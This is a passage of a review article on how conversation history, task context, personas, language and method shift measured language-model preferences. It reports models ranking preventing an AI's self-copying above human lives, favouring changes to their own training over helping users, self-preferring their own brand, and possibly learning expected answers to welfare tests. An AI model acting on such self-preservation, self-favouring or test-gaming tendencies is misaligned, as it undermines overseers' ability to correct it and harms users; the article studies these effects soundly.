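By this definition, every kind of history made the models more likely to say "yes", by about 9 points on average. The increase was larger after a run of rejections than after a run of approvals. In Temkit's measurements of token probabilities in two small models, the chance of "yes" also rose in every condition. The evidence that history changes judgments is therefore better than the evidence that models copy their earlier verdicts. The overall d also understates the change, because the positive score for "yes" histories partly cancels the negative scores for the other two.

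The size of the effect is also uncertain. About 7 per cent of the answers were neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no", and d ranges from −0.03 to −0.32 depending on which they would have been. The claim about five turns was made without data on shorter histories, and in one of the two models whose token probabilities Temkit read, fifty turns did shift the answers more than five.

AMEL measures judgments, so its results apply to preferences only by analogy. Whether code contains a security hole does not depend on the judge, unlike the choice between a kayak and $3,000. The result most likely to carry over to preferences is that the shift was more than twice as large for items where the model's answers already varied (d = −0.36) as for items where it always gave the same answer (d = −0.15). A fixed shift in log-odds would produce this pattern, which suggests that conversation history would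 mostly change preferences between outcomes with close scores.

### When the question changes the thing measured

Even the first question in a conversation may change what it is meant to measure. Some welfare studies ask a model to rate its own state, such as how happy it is from 0 to 9. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes, which are measurements taken directly from a model's internal numbers. To build a happiness probe, for example, they told a model to respond happily or sadly and found the direction in which its internal numbers differed between the two. The study covered four states in eight open models, over 100 ten-turn conversations. They took no position on whether the models experience anything.

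The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same point when the user's real next message followed. In the cases with a clear positive relationship between probe readings and ratings, the reading after the question explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.0 per cent for the reading before it.

A question about the length of the previous response shifted the probe's reading just as much, so the shift does not come from asking about feelings. Any new message of this kind seems to change the state that the probe reads. The relationship between the probe and the rating may be stronger afterwards partly because the probe reads the same token from which the model produces its rating. A rating of this kind is weak evidence about the model's state during the earlier conversation.

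### Priming tests closer to preferences

Two studies test something closer to elicited preferences. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true attitude" to him. The model's stated attitude moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when the prompt had presented the topic as a free choice. The paper's second experiment was preregistered and used 900 runs. It is one of the better-controlled tests of whether a model's own text changes its later evaluations, though it covers only one model and one politician.

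Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked for a model's position, gave it a task, and asked again. For GPT-5, ten rounds of debate with another model produced a 54.7 per cent shift in stated beliefs on moral and safety questions. Reading long political texts produced a 13.5 per cent shift on political questions, while doing its own web research produced a shift of only 1.7 per cent. The history contained arguments, so much of the effect is persuasion. The debates also used questions on which models tend to disagree, and answers to such questions are the easiest to change.

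Neither study fits utility scores to pairwise choices or varies only the preceding questions. Together with Armstrong's results and AMEL, they make it very likely that history can change a stated preference, but they give little evidence of how often it would reorder a list of 500 outcomes. Researchers could test this directly with few resources by asking the same pairs in fresh conversations and in long ones, then comparing the two sets of scores.

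### Designs that isolate order

The simplest design starts a new conversation for every question. If any memory feature in the chat product is off, nothing carries over between questions, and the answers to identical prompts are independent draws. This design uses more compute because the model has to process the instructions again each time.

If the questions must share a conversation, the researcher can shuffle them differently in each run. This keeps a question from always following the same one, but it doesn't restore the answers that a fresh conversation would give. When Temkit had three models judge 21 items in a row, their answers differed from those in fresh conversations by an average of 0.116 when good and bad items alternated and 0.015 when the items were sorted, although shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the sorted sequence.

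A Latin square puts each question in each place equally often, but it does not by itself balance which question comes before which. With the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, B follows A three times and A never follows B. In the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, every question follows every other exactly once. For an odd number of questions, a researcher needs two squares to achieve this balance. Balancing immediate neighbours may not be enough for language models, because more distant turns may also affect answers. In two models that Temkit tested, five one-sided turns had the same effect whether they came at the start, came at the end or were scattered through a conversation of fifty turns.

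A carry-over term estimates the effect instead of balancing it. For pairwise choices, the logistic formula becomes

log-odds(first option wins) = u(x) − u(y) + b + γ × h

where x is the first option and b is the lean towards it. The history h is +1 if the model chose the first option in the previous question and −1 if it chose the second, and γ is the strength of the carry-over. If γ is 0.5 and b is zero, an even choice goes to the first option 62 per cent of the time after a first-option answer and 38 per cent after a second-option answer. Given Temkit's results on position, h could also be the average over all earlier answers.

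The model produces h itself, so if it leans towards the first option in some conversations for reasons unrelated to its earlier answers, first-option answers will cluster together and look like carry-over. The mixed-effects version accounts for this by giving each conversation a random intercept. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses the same method to study users' habits in chat logs, with a fixed term for whether a phrase appeared in a user's first five sessions and a random intercept for each user. Armstrong avoided the problem by running every pair of questions with each possible first answer inserted, so that the model no longer determined h.

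Including a term for the turn number also helps, because answers can drift even without earlier survey questions. Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points on average over ten turns of ordinary conversation. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019), a study of a human survey on Facebook, estimated a similar position effect for each question and compared it with the effects in 200 random reshuffles of the data, which show how large an effect chance alone would produce.

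Answers from the same conversation also carry less information than independent ones. If each conversation has m answers with correlation ρ, the effective number of answers is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 conversations of 20 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 345 independent ones.

### Is a fresh conversation realistic?

One objection to resetting is that it measures a model in a condition users seldom create. People continue conversations, and Geng and colleagues point out that assistants now accumulate text from earlier sessions and from their own work without the user doing anything. If this history shifts preferences, those measured in a fresh conversation may differ from the ones that affect users.

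The objection is right that results from fresh conversations are limited in what they cover. But this does not justify asking all the questions in one long conversation, because fifty survey questions in a row are even less like ordinary use. Fresh conversations at least give every model the same starting point, which a comparison between models needs. They also reflect part of ordinary use, since every real conversation has a first message.

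Finding out what a model prefers during real use requires realistic histories, which a researcher can treat as a random facet, just like templates. Martorell and Bianchi asked their question at a given turn, recorded the answer, and deleted both before the conversation went on, so that measuring did not add to the history. A preference study could present the same pairwise choices at several points in many ordinary conversations and in fresh ones, then report the average shift and how much it varies between histories.

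## Does the task a model is working on change its preferences?

In ordinary use, a model usually faces a choice between two outcomes as part of a larger task, such as writing a news article that has to favour one of two countries. This larger task is the deployment context. It specifies what the model should write but doesn't assign it an identity.

The most direct test of whether the task changes a model's preferences is *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which Filip Trhlik and colleagues at Cambridge and Microsoft published in June 2026. They put the same choices into five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script and a neutral condition. Each question has a context line above it and a task line below it, which for Reddit are "You are writing a Reddit post" and "Write a Reddit post arguing your position and declare which option you prefer". The models were two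 Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could write up to 768 tokens before answering and were told in a system message never to refuse or declare a tie. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, and the two experiments contain over 1.2 million choices.

### Country rankings

The first experiment revisits an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), who concluded from 20.3 million choices that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two, on democracy and life expectancy, had factual answers. In every context, they asked about each pair of countries 20 times in each order, then dropped answers that changed with the order, about a fifth of the total. Context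 also affected how often answers to the two orders matched, which for Claude was 92 per cent of the time in the neutral condition and 72 per cent in Reddit posts.

Of 300 comparisons between two contexts, 37 per cent showed a significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. To see whether smaller changes would do the same, Trhlik and colleagues reworded the context and task lines and varied the temperature, using only the larger Llama model:

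| What changed | Tests | Significant | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 60 | 22 | 37% | 3 |
| Wording of the two lines | 30 | 3 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 | 5% | 7.5 |

The three percentages are roughly comparable as detection rates because each test compares two conditions on the same 105 pairs of countries, with the same number of repeats except at temperature zero, where there was only one repeat. They differ in precision because they come from different numbers of tests. With 30 tests, three or more would be significant about 19 per cent of the time even if rewording had no effect. The 5 per cent for temperature is what chance would produce.

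These results are not comparable as effect sizes, because with enough repeats even a tiny difference becomes significant. The standard form of the test also adds up the changes in how often the first-listed country of each pair wins. If a context raises Kenya against every rival, the changes partly cancel, because Kenya comes first in some pairs and second in others. A separate test on each country's rank avoids this problem and corrects for the number of tests. By that test, shifts were significant in 36 per cent of cases between contexts and 9 per cent between wordings.

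In both tests, therefore, context mattered more than this rewording. But the rewording was slight ("composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one), while Trhlik and colleagues deliberately chose contexts that differed widely. In *Bouba Beats Kiki*, a more varied set of fifty wordings reversed some preferences, so these tests do not show that context matters more than wording in general.

The size of the shift is easier to see in the gap between the average rank of the southern countries and that of the northern ones. The gap is 7.5 if every northern country ranks above every southern one, and 0 if neither group has the advantage. For the larger Llama model on the subjective questions, it was:

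| Context | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Most of the context effect here comes from the vlog. Without it, the gap varies by 0.47 across contexts, not much more than the 0.27 change from rewording the neutral condition. Relative to its own average, each of the five models leaned further towards the Global South in vlogs and further towards the Global North in the neutral condition. On the subjective questions, Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the Global South overall, so not every model shares the northern bias found in the original audit.

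Claude was the most sensitive to context, with 33 of 60 comparisons significant, and the smaller Llama was the least, with 15. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity grows with capability, but some of the difference may arise because a shift of the same size is easier to detect in a steadier model. Rankings can also change a great deal when the underlying scores barely move. In a side experiment, nine models wrote essays, posts and scripts on 100 topics, and classifiers scored the texts for emotion and personality. The ranking of the models changed with the context, but the median difference from a reference text was only 0.3 percentage points.

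### Utility scores that are stable and unstable at once

The second experiment used 50 outcomes modelled on those of Mazeika and colleagues, covering money, human lives by region, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. The models compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, and each context got its own set of Thurstone scores. Three results seem to conflict:

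- The rankings from two contexts have an average Spearman correlation of 0.96.
- In at least one pair of contexts, 60.8 per cent of outcomes differ significantly in rank.
- The ratio between two outcomes' scores, which Trhlik and colleagues call an exchange rate, shifts by a median factor of 2.47.

The high rank correlation, the 60.8 per cent figure and the ratios can all be true. With 50 outcomes, the correlation would still be 0.96 if every outcome moved four places, and the average move was only 2.5. Extreme outcomes such as nuclear war also keep it high because they stay near the bottom in every context. The 60.8 per cent figure counts an outcome if it moved between any two of the five contexts, so each outcome has ten chances to be counted. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9 per cent were significant. The ratios depend on the distances between scores, which can change without changing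 the order.

The outcomes that moved most were often close together to begin with. The 14 outcomes about human life differ only in the region and in whether someone gains a year of healthy life or avoids death. Qwen's rankings of these 14 in its two least similar contexts correlated at only 0.42. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other contexts.

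Trhlik and colleagues also name self-preservation as a domain where instability is concentrated, but their data hardly support this. The domain has only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context. In this domain, 22 per cent of comparisons were significant, the same as the average for all domains.

### Why ratios of utilities are fragile

Thurstone scores have no natural zero, so Trhlik and colleagues set the score of the outcome "No change from the current state occurs" to zero in every context. A ratio then compares how far two outcomes lie from the status quo. This choice is sensible, but the model's preference for the status quo is also measured and can shift with the context.

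Suppose that, with the status quo set to zero, saving a life scores 4 and receiving a million dollars scores 2, so the ratio is 2. If the model rates the status quo one point higher in another context and everything else the same, the scores become 3 and 1 and the ratio becomes 3. If the status quo rises by 1.8 points instead, the scores become 2.2 and 0.2 and the ratio becomes 11. The gap between the life and the money is 2 in all three cases, so the model would choose the life over the money equally often. Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which ranked the status quo much lower in Reddit posts. For one in twenty pairs of outcomes, Mistral's largest ratio was at least 155 times its smallest.

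The figure of 2.47 is the average of five medians, which range from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. Each median compares the largest of five ratios with the smallest, so adding more contexts could raise it but not lower it. Between two contexts, the typical factor is 1.55. Some of that is noise, but the rewording and temperature checks covered only the country experiment, so there is no noise baseline to subtract. Each score is based on 980 choices per context, so noise is probably a serious problem only for outcomes that score close to zero.

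Ratios of utility scores also don't measure how much money a model treats as equivalent to a life. Trhlik and colleagues compared the score for saving a life with the scores for $1 million and $100 million, and found that this ratio varied by a factor of 1.89. They conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, but that would follow only if utility rose in proportion to money. Suppose $1 million scores 5 and $10 million scores 6. If the score for a life rises from 5 to 6, its ratio to the score for $1 million rises by 20 per cent, but its monetary equivalent rises tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million.

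Much of the shift in ratios depends on the model writing at length in the given genre. When Qwen had to answer with a label and no reasoning, as in most earlier utility studies, its median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36. The order of outcomes still changed, but the share of outcomes that shifted significantly fell from 70 to 56 per cent. In the country experiment, removing the reasoning raised the number of significant comparisons for the larger Llama from 22 to 41 of 60, even though the north-south gap varied less across contexts.

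### Is the neutral condition neutral?

Trhlik and colleagues argue that asking with no context is itself a context. In the utility experiment, the neutral condition differed from the others more than any context except Reddit did. Reasoning in the neutral condition was formal and contained the most hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "might", and the verdict tended to come late. The verdict came earliest in the news context.

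The argument is sound in principle, because a short prompt is still a prompt. The evidence is less clear because the study's neutral condition has no context line but does have a task line, "Write a comparison and declare which option you prefer", which calls for a formal, balanced comparison. The neutral condition was also not far from the other conditions, since the words models used in it were very similar to those in news articles.

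Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026), an opinion piece by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, argues that models have no preferences at all. Mastykarz says that a model asked in an empty chat which web framework to use will probably recommend React, the most common one in its training data, but will recommend Svelte, a rival framework, in a project that already contains Svelte files. He offers no measurements, and a default that appears reliably in an empty chat is still a regularity in choices, so it is a preference on the thin definition. The switch to Svelte also doesn't show that the model lacks fixed preferences. Svelte is often the better advice for a project that already uses it, so an adviser with fixed preferences would switch too.

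### Whose preference does a Reddit post express?

The main objection to the study follows from the same point. A model that writes a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would argue. If so, the verdict is the imagined poster's and shows little about what the model would choose for itself.

Some of the results fit this explanation well. In Reddit posts, Claude ranked being in debt higher than in other contexts and was relatively more favourable to a crash in the American housing market. These positions are odd as considered choices but unsurprising in a post meant to provoke discussion. The vlog moved the country rankings furthest towards the south, and Trhlik and colleagues say this context makes the model speak as the user who delivers the script. That is close to assigning a persona, which they meant to avoid.

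Trhlik and colleagues concede that they cannot tell a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects, but they argue that their claims about context hold whatever the cause. This is right for a newspaper that publishes the model's articles, because the newspaper cares which country an article favours and not why. The argument is weaker for their safety conclusions, because a fictional vlogger's wish to avoid being shut down is poor evidence that the model would resist a shutdown while running a company's servers. They also suggest that contexts may activate separate "judgement systems" learned from different kinds of training text, but none of their experiments tests this.

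To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the model, in a fresh conversation, which option a typical vlog would favour. If these predictions match the shifts, the shifts probably come from the genre. Researchers could also place the choices in tasks that have no narrator, such as allocating a budget in a spreadsheet. Both explanations may be partly true, since GPT-4o's stated attitude to Putin moved towards the view in an essay it had just written.

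### Who asks, and why: Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tested a kind of context that doesn't involve genre, and it reports the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each new model. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) was the first to assess model welfare, and the assessment included pairwise choices between tasks. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a test of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 done outside Anthropic, used similar comparisons and found that ratings of tasks changed with the format of the answer.

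In its card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of tasks and varied the question it was given. It scored the tasks from these choices and compared the scores with internal representations of emotion words. When the question was formal, casual or about which task the model would most enjoy, high scores went with the representation of "awestruck". When the question was which task would be most helpful, the strongest link was with "desperate". The helpfulness question therefore seems to measure something different from the other three.

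A further test set changes that the model itself had suggested to its situation, such as having input into its own training, against being helpful or harmless to users. One version of the question asked plainly which situation the model would prefer. Another began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and another noted that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose the change over a small favour to a user, such as saving someone a few hours:

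| Model | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The card gives inconsistent figures for Mythos Preview. One passage gives 83 per cent for the welfare-team version, as in the table, and another gives 91 per cent for that version and 83 per cent for the one with the note on training. The second passage appears to have swapped the figures, given the pattern in the other two models and Anthropic's statement that the order of the models is the same in every version, which holds only with the table's figures. With either set of figures, the rate rises by at least 24 points when the prompt mentions the welfare team. If the table is right, the comparison between models is more robust to changes in the prompt than any single rate.

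Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer only 8 per cent of the time. It was much steadier than the models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), whose answers on a welfare scale were generally not consistent across equivalent prompts. But Mythos Preview's answers in Anthropic's test also shifted by at least 24 points between framings, so checking only wording and order would have made the 83 per cent figure look like a stable fact about the model.

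These shifts can't come from a fictional narrator, but they may still come from guesses about what the questioner wants. Mentioning the welfare team hints at the expected answer, and the note on training comes close to stating it. Training could also affect these guesses. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on a later card, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 responds to welfare questions as if it had been trained how to answer them. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that the assessment of Claude Mythos 5 followed procedures similar to the earlier ones. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the welfare results for that model look broadly similar to those of its recent predecessors, but suspects that the model is just better at giving the right answers to test questions. If so, a smaller framing effect in a newer model would not by itself be evidence of steadier preferences,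 because the model could have learned one expected answer for every framing.

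## How much do personas and languages change preferences?

Mentioning the welfare team told Claude something about who was asking. Researchers can also change who takes part in a conversation by telling the model to play a character, by telling it who the user is, or by writing to it in another language. Studies often call the first two "personas", but the three changes answer different questions:

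| Change | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You believe that order matters more than freedom" | How far can the author of a system prompt move the model's answers? |
| User identity | "I am a 60-year-old woman" | Does the model treat different people differently? |
| Language | The same question in Korean | Do people who write in different languages get the same answer? |

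A large shift in a model's preferences can be harmless or a fault, depending on whether the user asked for it. A model that argues against its usual views after being told to play a hardline conservative is following instructions. Suggesting a lower salary to a woman than to a man is a fault, because neither of them asked for different treatment.

### Playing a political character

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave a 70-item political questionnaire to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.1. They wrote twelve system prompts that each described a character in 70 to 250 words, addressing the model as "you". Three characters were economically left-wing, three economically right-wing, three libertarian and three authoritarian, and each set ran from moderate to radical. A thirteenth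 prompt contained no character. Each model answered the questionnaire ten times under each prompt, giving 63,700 answers in total, which the researchers converted into scores from 0 to 100 on four axes.

The system prompt accounted for 88 per cent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 per cent on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The choice of model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 per cent, and the interaction between prompt and model for 8 and 5 per cent.

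Like any variance share, these depend on the levels that the researchers sampled, and Bućan and colleagues concede that the large share is "partly by construction" because they chose characters to span the ideological space. The published shares allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose weaker characters had moved every model half as far, while the average differences between models and the noise stayed the same. Halving the distances divides the variance from prompts and interactions by four. On the economic axis, the shares would then change as follows:

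| Strength of the characters | System prompt | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 88% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Half | 80% | 9% | 8% |
| A quarter | 58% | 26% | 6% |
| A tenth | 20% | 56% | 2% |

Characters a tenth as strong would move the models by about three points on average, and such personas would not be absurdly weak. To check the effect of prompt length, Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek a 228-word character with no political content. It moved the model by 3.9 points, compared with 37.8 for the four most extreme characters, so length alone does not produce the large shifts, at least in DeepSeek.

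An audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result. It kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire wording, and the choice of model accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance. As Bućan and colleagues point out, the two studies disagree because they varied different things. The 88 to 93 per cent figure comes from seven models and twelve deliberately partisan prompts, so it does not show how much of the variance personas would explain in ordinary use.

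A model with rigid guardrails would not necessarily produce a large model share, so that argument does not support Bućan and colleagues' claim that their small share is a real finding. If one model scores 90 and 10 for two opposite characters and another scores 50 for both, both models average 50. The model share is then zero, and the second model's rigidity appears only in the interaction between model and character. The distance each model moved from its starting point is better evidence. Averaged over the twelve characters, this ranged from 24 points (DeepSeek) to 33 points (Kimi K2), so all seven models' scores shifted.

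A model's starting point also limits how far a character can move it in each direction. Six of the seven models started on the left, so they had further to go to the right. The radical right-wing character moved the models 52 points on average, leaving them 11 points from the right-wing extreme. The radical left-wing one moved them 38 points, leaving them 8 points from the left-wing extreme. The larger shift to the right therefore doesn't show that the models are easier to push that way.

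### Telling the model who the user is

The effect of a user's identity depends heavily on how the model learns about it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's age, gender or race in seven models. Four of the cues stated the identity or gave a typical name, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written by real people of that group or generated by a model. The tasks included medical, legal and salary advice, checking medical claims, and judging who was at fault in Reddit posts.

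Answers under different cues about the user correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but the cues led to very different conclusions about bias. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, a name in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in one, real conversation histories in nine, and a direct statement of the attribute in the user's message in 20. For example, models suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

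As with long lists of outcomes, the high correlation mostly reflects the large differences between questions, so it is weak evidence about the small gaps between groups that a study of bias measures. With real histories, White users often received lower scores than Black users, but outright statements reversed this gap on two tasks.

The nine differences found with real conversation histories are probably the least certain. The team used only five conversations per group, did not match them for topic, and treated every answer as a separate observation in the significance test. A difference between two groups could therefore come from the particular conversations chosen, just as many repeats of a few templates can make a wording effect look like a preference.

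Weeber and colleagues recommend testing several cues. It is better to report results for each cue than to average them, because cues are not interchangeable the way templates are. A user who says "I am 60" before asking about pay may seem to want advice for a 60-year-old, while a name does not suggest such a request.

### Telling the model which model it is

Researchers can also change the identity that a model takes to be its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word in a list of positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "war". In ChatGPT's web interface, GPT-4o wrote GPT after the positive words and its rivals' names after the negative ones. Through the API, which has no built-in system prompt, the preference disappeared. Without that prompt, GPT-4o did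 not seem to know its own name, and when Lehr and colleagues asked which version of Claude it was, it said Claude 2.0.

They then added one line to the system prompt, saying either that the model was ChatGPT or that it was the rival. The table shows how often GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT:

| Condition | Against Gemini | Against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Web interface | 98% | 90% |
| Programming interface, no identity | 53% | 51% |
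| "You are ChatGPT" | 94% | 91% |
| "You are" the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception to the reversal, with no clear preference between the two names when the prompt said it was ChatGPT. The effect also held for an invented model called Kingo, which the models could not have read about.

Whether this counts as a stable preference depends on how the researcher describes the outcomes. GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini changed completely with one line of text, but under both identities it preferred the model it was supposed to be. The same ambiguity affects outcomes such as "you are shut down", because the system prompt helps determine what "you" refers to. A study that uses such outcomes needs to report what the model was told about itself, even if that was nothing.

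Changing the identity had much less effect where a preference was already lopsided. Gemini favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 97 per cent of choices when told it was Gemini and 96 per cent when told it was Claude. Effects on practical decisions were also small in absolute terms. GPT-4o rated a job applicant who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12. Differences this small can still decide between two similar candidates.

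### Language, translation and cultural role-play

Asking a question in Korean can change a model's answer for several reasons. The translation may have changed the question's meaning. The model may have learned different associations from Korean text. It may also infer that the user is Korean and give the answer it predicts a Korean person would give. Comparing English and Korean answers does not separate these effects.

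Translation errors may not be politically neutral either. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured the probability that ten models assign to texts by different parties. Across ten languages, texts by social democratic parties were generally the most predictable to the models and those by nationalist parties the least. In a separate set of European Parliament speeches, the models tended to translate a group's speeches worse if those speeches were less predictable to them. A machine-translated questionnaire could therefore distort statements from the political fringes more than moderate ones, which would look like an effect of language on the model's politics.

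Four versions of each question help to separate the explanations:

1. the English original
2. the same question translated into Korean and back, then asked in English
3. the question asked and answered in Korean
4. the English original, with an instruction to answer as a native Korean speaker

Comparing the first and second versions estimates the damage from translation, comparing the second and third estimates the effect of the language itself, and comparing the first and fourth shows the effect of cultural role-play. The estimate of translation damage is rough because the second version has been translated twice, and translating back can fix an error in the Korean. The third version may also prompt some role-play, since the model can infer something about the user from the language.

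Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the original, the native-language answer and the native-speaker persona on 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, such as how to handle a conflict at work. They used 12 other languages and eight models. To choose each translation, they generated 32 candidates, translated each back into English four times, and compared the results with the original. In one test, the models had to recommend confronting the other person, disengaging, or redirecting the conflict, for instance through mediation:

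| Recommendation | English question | Native-speaker persona in English | Question in the native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Disengage | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |

The persona reproduced only about a third of the move away from confrontation seen in native-language answers. It preserved some of the differences between languages, since languages with more confrontation in native-language answers often had more under the persona too. Two other persona wordings, tested in a smaller sample, also led to more confrontation than the native language did.

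Translation quality does not seem to explain the gap. Won and Hu repeated the analysis using only translations whose back-translations scored at least 0.95 for similarity to the original, which left between 139 questions in Japanese and 463 in Spanish. In all 12 languages, the gaps in confrontation and redirection between the persona and the native language had the same direction as in the full data. However, the similarity score compares overall meaning, so it could miss a small error that reverses a stance, such as a dropped "not". The study does not show which method comes closer to the advice real speakers would give.

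Professional human translations avoid much of this problem. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, took 24 questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already put into eight European languages. They asked each question with its five possible answers in all 120 orders, with letters or numbers as labels and three different endings to the prompt. This makes 720 versions of each question per language and 5,760 across all eight. This design can show whether answers differ more between languages than between formats within one language.

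The team first screened more than thirty open models, and only seven were consistent enough to study further. The most consistent was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but its most common answer to a question still made up only 59 per cent of its answers on average, or 77 per cent when "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as the same. Its consistency varied by question. It almost always took the same side on paying taxes for the environment, across languages and formats, but its answers on whether work comes before leisure were spread almost evenly between agreement, neutrality and disagreement.

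The seven models gave language-specific answers, but only to some questions. Labat and colleagues therefore conclude that the models neither answer alike in every language nor hold a separate set of values for each.

That result helps reconcile conflicting findings in earlier work. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found models relatively consistent in tests that included translations into Chinese, German and Japanese, while Helwe and colleagues (2025) reported a strong language effect. As Lerner and Yvon note, Helwe's team used machine translation and did not control for prompt format. The two studies also used different questions, which could explain some of the disagreement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested eight open models in 14 languages, found a larger language effect on the economic axis of a political questionnaire than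 on the social one. The economic axis has only 18 questions, so its scores are also noisier.

### Characters or instructions?

Large persona effects have two common interpretations. The first is that preferences belong to characters. A model can produce many characters, and the helpful assistant is only the default, so it makes no sense to ask what the model prefers without saying which character is answering. The second is that the effects show only that models follow instructions. On this view, answers given in a persona don't show that the model's own preferences have changed, just as playing a revolutionary doesn't show that an actor's politics have changed.

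The political study fits the second interpretation well, because its prompts nearly supply the answers. One prompt describes a radical left-wing character who regards all wealth as structural theft, and the questionnaire then asks about economics. Models from seven companies also shifted on much the same questions, with correlations between their shifts of 0.34 to 0.46 for moderate characters and 0.66 to 0.81 for the most extreme ones. One would expect this if the prompt text determined most of the answers.

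Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers when playing the radical character than when playing the one a step milder. Bućan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't simply mirror the character, perhaps because training restrains extreme answers. But a model playing a revolutionary convincingly might also reject moderate left-wing policies as half-measures, and the result is exploratory.

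In a follow-up experiment, the prompts gave the characters views on economics and government but none on social tradition. The models' society scores still varied by 32 to 62 points between characters, so the models filled in views the prompts had left out. This is consistent with the models building whole characters, although overlap between the questionnaire's axes could also produce it.

Lehr and colleagues argue from three controls that self-preference is more than role-play. The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT, which rules out the explanation that mentioning a name makes it more attractive. An instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect, but this is weaker evidence, because a model playing a role can also fail to remove a bias on request. Finally, models with no system prompt still preferred "me" to "not me". That may only reflect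 the words that "me" and "not me" tend to appear with in ordinary text, which would not require the model to have an identity.

The two interpretations make different predictions about topics that a persona doesn't cover. If preferences belong to characters, a new character may bring new preferences on everything, including kayaks and carbon taxes. If the model is only following instructions, its default preferences should return wherever the instructions don't specify an answer. DeepSeek's political preferences shifted only slightly under the character with no political content, which favours the second prediction. But this is a single result from one model, and the character, a reflective inquirer, may not differ much from the default assistant.

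## Do different measuring methods find the same preferences?

Researchers can keep the persona and language fixed and change how they measure a preference. For example, they can ask how many points a model would give up to avoid an outcome instead of asking which of two outcomes it prefers. If both methods measure the same preference, they should rank the outcomes the same way.

Earlier studies could not show whether different measuring methods find the same preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) offered models trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, and found coherent preferences in only 10.4 per cent of the combinations of model and category they tested. The two teams used different models, outcomes and methods, so any of these could explain the disagreement. In August 2026, Hung changed the method while keeping the outcomes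 and models fixed. Trhlik and colleagues had similarly changed the deployment context while keeping the method fixed.

### Five instruments for fifteen outcomes

Hung's 15 outcomes concern the treatment of AI systems. They include shutdown, the deletion of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), human oversight, criticism, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Eight models, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, faced each outcome five times through each of five instruments, which took 11,400 calls:

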